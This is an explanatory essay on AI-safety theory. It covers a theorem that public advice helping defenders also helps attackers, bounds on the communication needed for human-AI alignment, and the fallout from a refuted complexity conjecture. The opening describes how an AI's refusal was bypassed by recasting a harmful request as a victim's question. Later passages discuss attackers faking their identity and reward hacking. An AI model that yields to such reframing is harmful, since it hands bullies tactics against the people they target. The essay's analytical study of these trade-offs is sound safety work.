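### Advice that an attacker can also read

*Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (Mattsson, Berker and colleagues, 2026) opens with a familiar trick for getting around an AI's refusal. Claude Opus 5.5 refused to help a user make a coworker unhappy, but when the user claimed to be the likely victim and asked which tactics to expect, it listed them. A bully can ask the same question as a victim. The user holds the hidden information here, so the AI can't tell whether this is someone it should serve.

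Could a clever enough AI find an answer that helps only the victim? In the model, a defender and an attacker play a game once, and whatever one gains the other loses. Both know the payoffs, but they may lack the computing power to find their best strategies, meaning those with the best guaranteed result against any opponent. The AI has no such limit. Mattsson and colleagues prove that three conditions can't all hold:

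- **Maximal helpfulness:** in every game, the advice lets the defender work out her best strategy.
- **Non-maximal harmfulness:** in at least one game, the attacker still can't work out his.
- **No situational awareness:** the AI gives the same advice whoever asks, and both sides can read and interpret it.

The proof assumes that the attacker can compute anything the defender can, and can also solve systems of linear equations. It does not cover games with certain exact ties, which are rare.

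A small example shows why the defender's best strategy reveals the attacker's. Suppose the defender can guard one of three gates. If the attacker chooses an unguarded gate, she loses 3 at the north gate, 1 at the south and 0.5 at the east. If he chooses the guarded gate, she loses nothing. Her best strategy is to guard the north gate with probability 3/4 and the south gate with probability 1/4.

An attacker who reads this can work out the average damage he would do. It is 1/4 × 3 = 0.75 at the north gate, 3/4 × 1 = 0.75 at the south and 0.5 at the east, so he rules out the east gate. He then looks for a probability q of attacking the north gate that leaves her equally badly off whether she guards north or south:

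1 − q = 3q, so q = 1/4.

That is his best strategy. In a game with thousands of options, the hard part is finding out which ones are worth using, and the defender's strategy reveals them. That leaves only linear equations, which many processors working at once can solve quickly. Computer scientists believe that parallel processing can't speed up solving the whole game from scratch in this way.

The theorem follows because public advice that lets the defender find her best strategy also lets an equally capable attacker find it and then calculate his own.

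"Maximal harm" means that the attacker knows his best strategy. The defender can still be better off than she would be without the AI. If both sides chose gates at random, she would lose 1 on average. With public advice she loses 0.75. With private advice, and an attacker who still chose at random, she would lose about 0.67. Making the advice public therefore reduces its benefit to her in this example. Mattsson and colleagues acknowledge that this model makes the trade-off hard to quantify.

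### Telling both sides where the treasure is

Their other model is about missing information instead of missing computing power. A treasure is equally likely to be in either of two places, and the AI knows which. Each player searches one place. If only one player picks the right place, that player gets 1 and the other gets 0. If both are right or both are wrong, each gets 1/2.

If only the defender learns the location, she always goes there. Half the time the attacker guesses right and they split the treasure. Otherwise she gets all of it, so she averages 1/2 × 1/2 + 1/2 × 1 = 3/4 of the treasure.

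| Who learns the location | Defender's average | Attacker's average |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Defender only | 3/4 | 1/4 |
| Both | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Public advice doesn't help her in this game, but it can in others. Mattsson and colleagues give an example with four equally likely situations. Only the defender's choice matters in two of them, and only the attacker's matters in the other two. The player whose choice matters wins if they know which situation they are in. If the AI always announces the situation, each side wins half the time. If it announces the situation only when the defender's choice matters, she wins all of those cases and half the rest on average, or 3/4 overall. The attacker can infer from the AI's silence that his choice matters, but not which choice is right. The best such policy can be very hard to compute, even in a restricted class of security games.

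An AI that knows more can also make things worse when the two sides' interests are not exactly opposed. In one of the paper's examples, the defender is equally likely to be strong or weak, and an attacker who doesn't know which launches a minor attack, giving her a payoff of 2. If an AI knows her strength and can prove it, it does so when she is strong, the attacker stays away and she gets 3. When she is weak, the AI stays silent, but the attacker now takes silence to mean weakness and launches a major attack, which leaves her with −10. Her average payoff falls from 2 to −3.5.

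So a less informed AI may be able to help her even if a perfectly informed one can't. If everyone knew that the AI was ignorant, she would keep her 2. She would also keep it if the developer could commit the AI to silence in advance, which the model rules out.

### Which conditions could give way

Mattsson and colleagues suggest using the theorem to decide which condition to give up. The most promising one to give up is the AI's ignorance of who is asking. Developers already restrict early access to some of their strongest models to approved users. An AI could also ask follow-up questions that a real victim would find easy to answer, or encrypt its advice so that only the defender can read it. An attacker may invent experiences or behave well for several rounds to get useful advice later, so these checks work only if the AI can verify something or if pretending takes more effort than the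 advice is worth.

An AI system could also give deliberately imperfect advice. When asked for an answer that would help only a sincere person, Opus 5.5 recommended keeping brief notes and talking to a trusted colleague or manager, which is of little use to a bully. Nobody knows how much less such an answer helps a sincere person than a full one would. Competition also pushes developers towards fuller answers, since honest customers want them.

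Mattsson and colleagues point out that real AI systems are far more limited than the one in their model. The impossibility result doesn't depend on this difference, because a weaker AI can't give better advice. But the result might not carry over where real interactions differ from the model in other ways. Real attackers may have less computing power than the defender, or different beliefs, and people usually deal with an AI more than once. The two sides' interests are also seldom exactly opposed. The paper assumes exact opposition only because it makes helpfulness and harm easy to define.

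The theorem applies most directly to a public chatbot that can't tell its users apart and whose attackers are as capable as its defenders. Clever wording can't make it safe for such a system to give all the help it could. But the theorem doesn't settle whether a developer could greatly reduce harm by accepting 95 per cent of the possible help.

### How much people and AI systems have to tell each other

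An AI that knows whom to serve must still learn what that person wants. In *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, Nayebi (2025) asks how long this takes when the AI is capable enough to cooperate. *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2026) gives the bounds in their final form.

The model has N agents, some human and some AI, and M objectives. Each objective assigns every possible state of the world a score between 0 and 1. The agents start with different beliefs, exchange messages and update as perfect Bayesians. They agree once their expected scores on every objective differ by at most ε, with high probability. Nayebi proves that in the worst case any method of communication needs at least on the order of

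M · N² · log(1/ε) bits.

If a number is equally likely to be any of 1,000 values, telling someone which one it is takes about ten yes-or-no answers (the base-2 logarithm of 1,000), however intelligent the two people are.

By itself, this bound is a minor obstacle. For 1,000 objectives, 100 agents and a tolerance of 0.01, it comes to about 66 million bits, ignoring the constant factor that such bounds leave out. That is 8 megabytes, the size of a few photographs. Nayebi's conclusion that encoding "all human values" is intractable requires an enormous number of objectives, such as a separate one for every state of the world.

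A stronger bound depends on D, the number of states, and on ν, which measures how far apart the agents' initial beliefs are:

M · N² · (Dν + log(1/ε)) bits.

Two agents with one objective, ν = 0.1 and the same tolerance must exchange about 440 bits if the world is described by ten yes-or-no facts (1,024 states), and about 56 terabytes if it is described by 50. This bound applies only to methods in which each message changes beliefs by a limited amount and the agents first construct a shared starting belief in a particular way.

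Both bounds concern the hardest objectives that satisfy the model's conditions, but real objectives usually have more structure. A one-sentence rule against deleting files outside one folder determines what to do in billions of states. During training, a language model has also read a vast amount about what people want. If that reading counts as communication, the bound still applies, but much of the required communication has happened before anyone gives the model a task. Nayebi accepts that structure matters, and recommends agreeing on a few values and concentrating on the states most important for safety. The small set of utility functions for accepting correction, mentioned earlier, is Nayebi's attempt at this.

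Nayebi argues that if agreement is hard for perfectly rational agents with unlimited computing power and noiseless messages, it can only be harder in practice. That is right about noise and computing power, but less clearly right about rationality. A perfect Bayesian weighs the principal's estimate against its own beliefs, so the two may need a long exchange. An assistant that adopts her estimate agrees with her after one message per objective, however many states there are. She has to give it a new estimate whenever the situation changes, and the theorem does not cover that burden, which may be heavy.

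The model also covers agents who have to learn about each other's beliefs by sampling. If they disagree only about something that happens once in a million cases, they need on the order of a million samples to discover the disagreement. Nayebi infers from this that reward hacking is "globally inevitable" in large state spaces. The bound shows that testing on ordinary cases will miss rare ones, but it doesn't show that an AI will misbehave in those cases. Testers can also search for dangerous cases directly, as Nayebi recommends.

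For two agents with limited computing power and one objective, Nayebi calculates an upper limit on the number of steps one particular procedure might take. The limit is a number with about 19 trillion digits. It isn't an impossibility result, because it doesn't show that every procedure is slow.

### Theorems that rest on unproved mathematics

Nayebi's lower bounds on communication need no unproved assumption, because they concern the number of bits exchanged rather than computing time. Mattsson and colleagues' theorem is also proved, but it matters only if the attacker couldn't find his best strategy without advice. That requires DET, a class of problems that includes solving linear equations, to be smaller than P, the class of all problems a computer can solve in reasonable (polynomial) time. Computer scientists believe it is, but nobody has proved it. If they are wrong, the attacker doesn't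 need the advice, so withholding it doesn't protect anyone.

The paper also has a version that depends on the more famous conjecture that P ≠ NP. A defender divides guards of different strengths between two targets, and finding her best strategy reveals whether the guards can be split into two groups of equal total strength. No known method can determine this quickly for every set of strengths.

In October 2026, a widely used conjecture of this kind turned out to be false. A 3-SAT problem asks whether some setting of n true-or-false variables satisfies a list of conditions, each involving three of them. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, proposed in 1999, held that every algorithm for it needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, for some fixed c above zero. As Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), OpenAI found an algorithm whose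 exponent grows only as fast as

n · log log n / √(log n).

This exponent grows only slightly more slowly than any fixed fraction of n, but that is enough to refute the hypothesis. For a million variables, it is still about 0.97n, with logarithms to base 2 and constants ignored. Anthropic also published a refutation.

Hundreds of theorems had the form "if the hypothesis is true, this problem is hard". They are still valid, but they no longer give any reason to think the problem is hard. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) notes that the new algorithms also give faster methods for problems such as Vertex Cover and Independent Set, so some of the old conclusions are now known to be false. But Fortnow points out that nothing has changed for the travelling salesman problem, because translating it into 3-SAT adds too many variables.

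Many other conclusions survive in a weaker form. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) replaces the failed hypothesis with an older one, from 1990, that the new algorithms don't contradict. For 3-SAT problems that can be drawn on a flat page without crossings, the failed hypothesis ruled out any algorithm whose exponent grows more slowly than √n. The 1990 hypothesis still rules out an exponent of n^0.49.

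The refutation also affects economic theory close to the treasure example. In *Honest signaling in zero-sum games is hard; and lying is even harder!*, Rubinstein (2015) studied the problem of deciding what to reveal to two opponents. Assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis, he proved that finding even a nearly optimal policy takes more than polynomial time. That result is now unsupported, unless someone can repair it as Brunner and colleagues repaired others. He also proved, without relying on the hypothesis, that getting within a certain percentage of the optimum is NP-hard. *Hardness Results for Signaling in Bayesian Zero-Sum and Network Routing Games* (2015) reaches related conclusions from other conjectures, including P ≠ NP, which the refutation doesn't affect.

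*Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth for Hyperclique and Orthogonal Vectors* (2026) argues that the refutations make unconditional lower bounds more important, though for general computers such bounds are far beyond current techniques. Developers who rely on a problem being too hard for an attacker are therefore usually relying on a conjecture.
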